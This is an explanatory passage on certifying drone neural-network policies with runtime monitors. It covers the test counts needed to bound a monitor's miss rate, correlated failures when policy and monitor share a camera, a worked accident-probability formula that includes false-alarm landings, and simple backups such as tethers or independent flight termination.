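A monitor does not by itself reduce the number of runs needed. To show that the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 failures and have it catch them all. If the policy fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting those failures takes about 3 million runs, as many as it would take to certify a failure rate of one in a million directly.

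The team can save runs by making failures more common, as Farid and colleagues did with hidden obstacles. It then has to assume that the monitor catches ordinary failures at least as well as staged ones. That assumption is doubtful when the policy and the monitor use the same camera. If a thin cable doesn't appear in the image, the policy fails and the monitor misses the failure, so the team can't simply multiply the two error rates. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to assuming that independently written programs fail independently.

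False alarms add a risk of their own, because an emergency landing can also hurt someone. Let f be the policy's failure rate, m the monitor's miss rate, a its false-alarm rate and s the chance that an emergency landing causes an accident. Then

P(accident) = f · m + [ f · (1 − m) + (1 − f) · a ] · s

If f, m and s are each one in 1,000 and a is 1%, the first term is one in a million, but the total is 12 in a million, with most of the accidents coming from unnecessary landings.

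A backup is easier to certify if it is simple enough to analyse without runs. For drones that must not leave their assigned area, EASA suggests a tether or an independent system that ends the flight once the drone crosses the boundary. An engineer can calculate the strength of a tether and add a safety factor, whatever the neural network does. But the tether protects only people outside the area, and the drone can still hit an obstacle inside it.
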